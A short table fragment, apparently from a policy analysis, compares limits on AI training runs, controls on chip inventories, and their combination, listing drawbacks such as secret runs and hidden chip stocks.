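| Developers can add ability without a large run | The cap misses much of the improvement | Most of the methods still need many chips | Event |
| Companies own the chips and use them for ordinary business | Chips can go on running existing models | Owners lose valuable equipment, and governments have to control private stocks | Inventory |
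| The two sides are unequal, and a lead may be decisive | One limit can apply to both, but a single secret run may be worth the risk | No ceiling or ratio is obviously fair, and a hidden stock may be worth the risk | Both |
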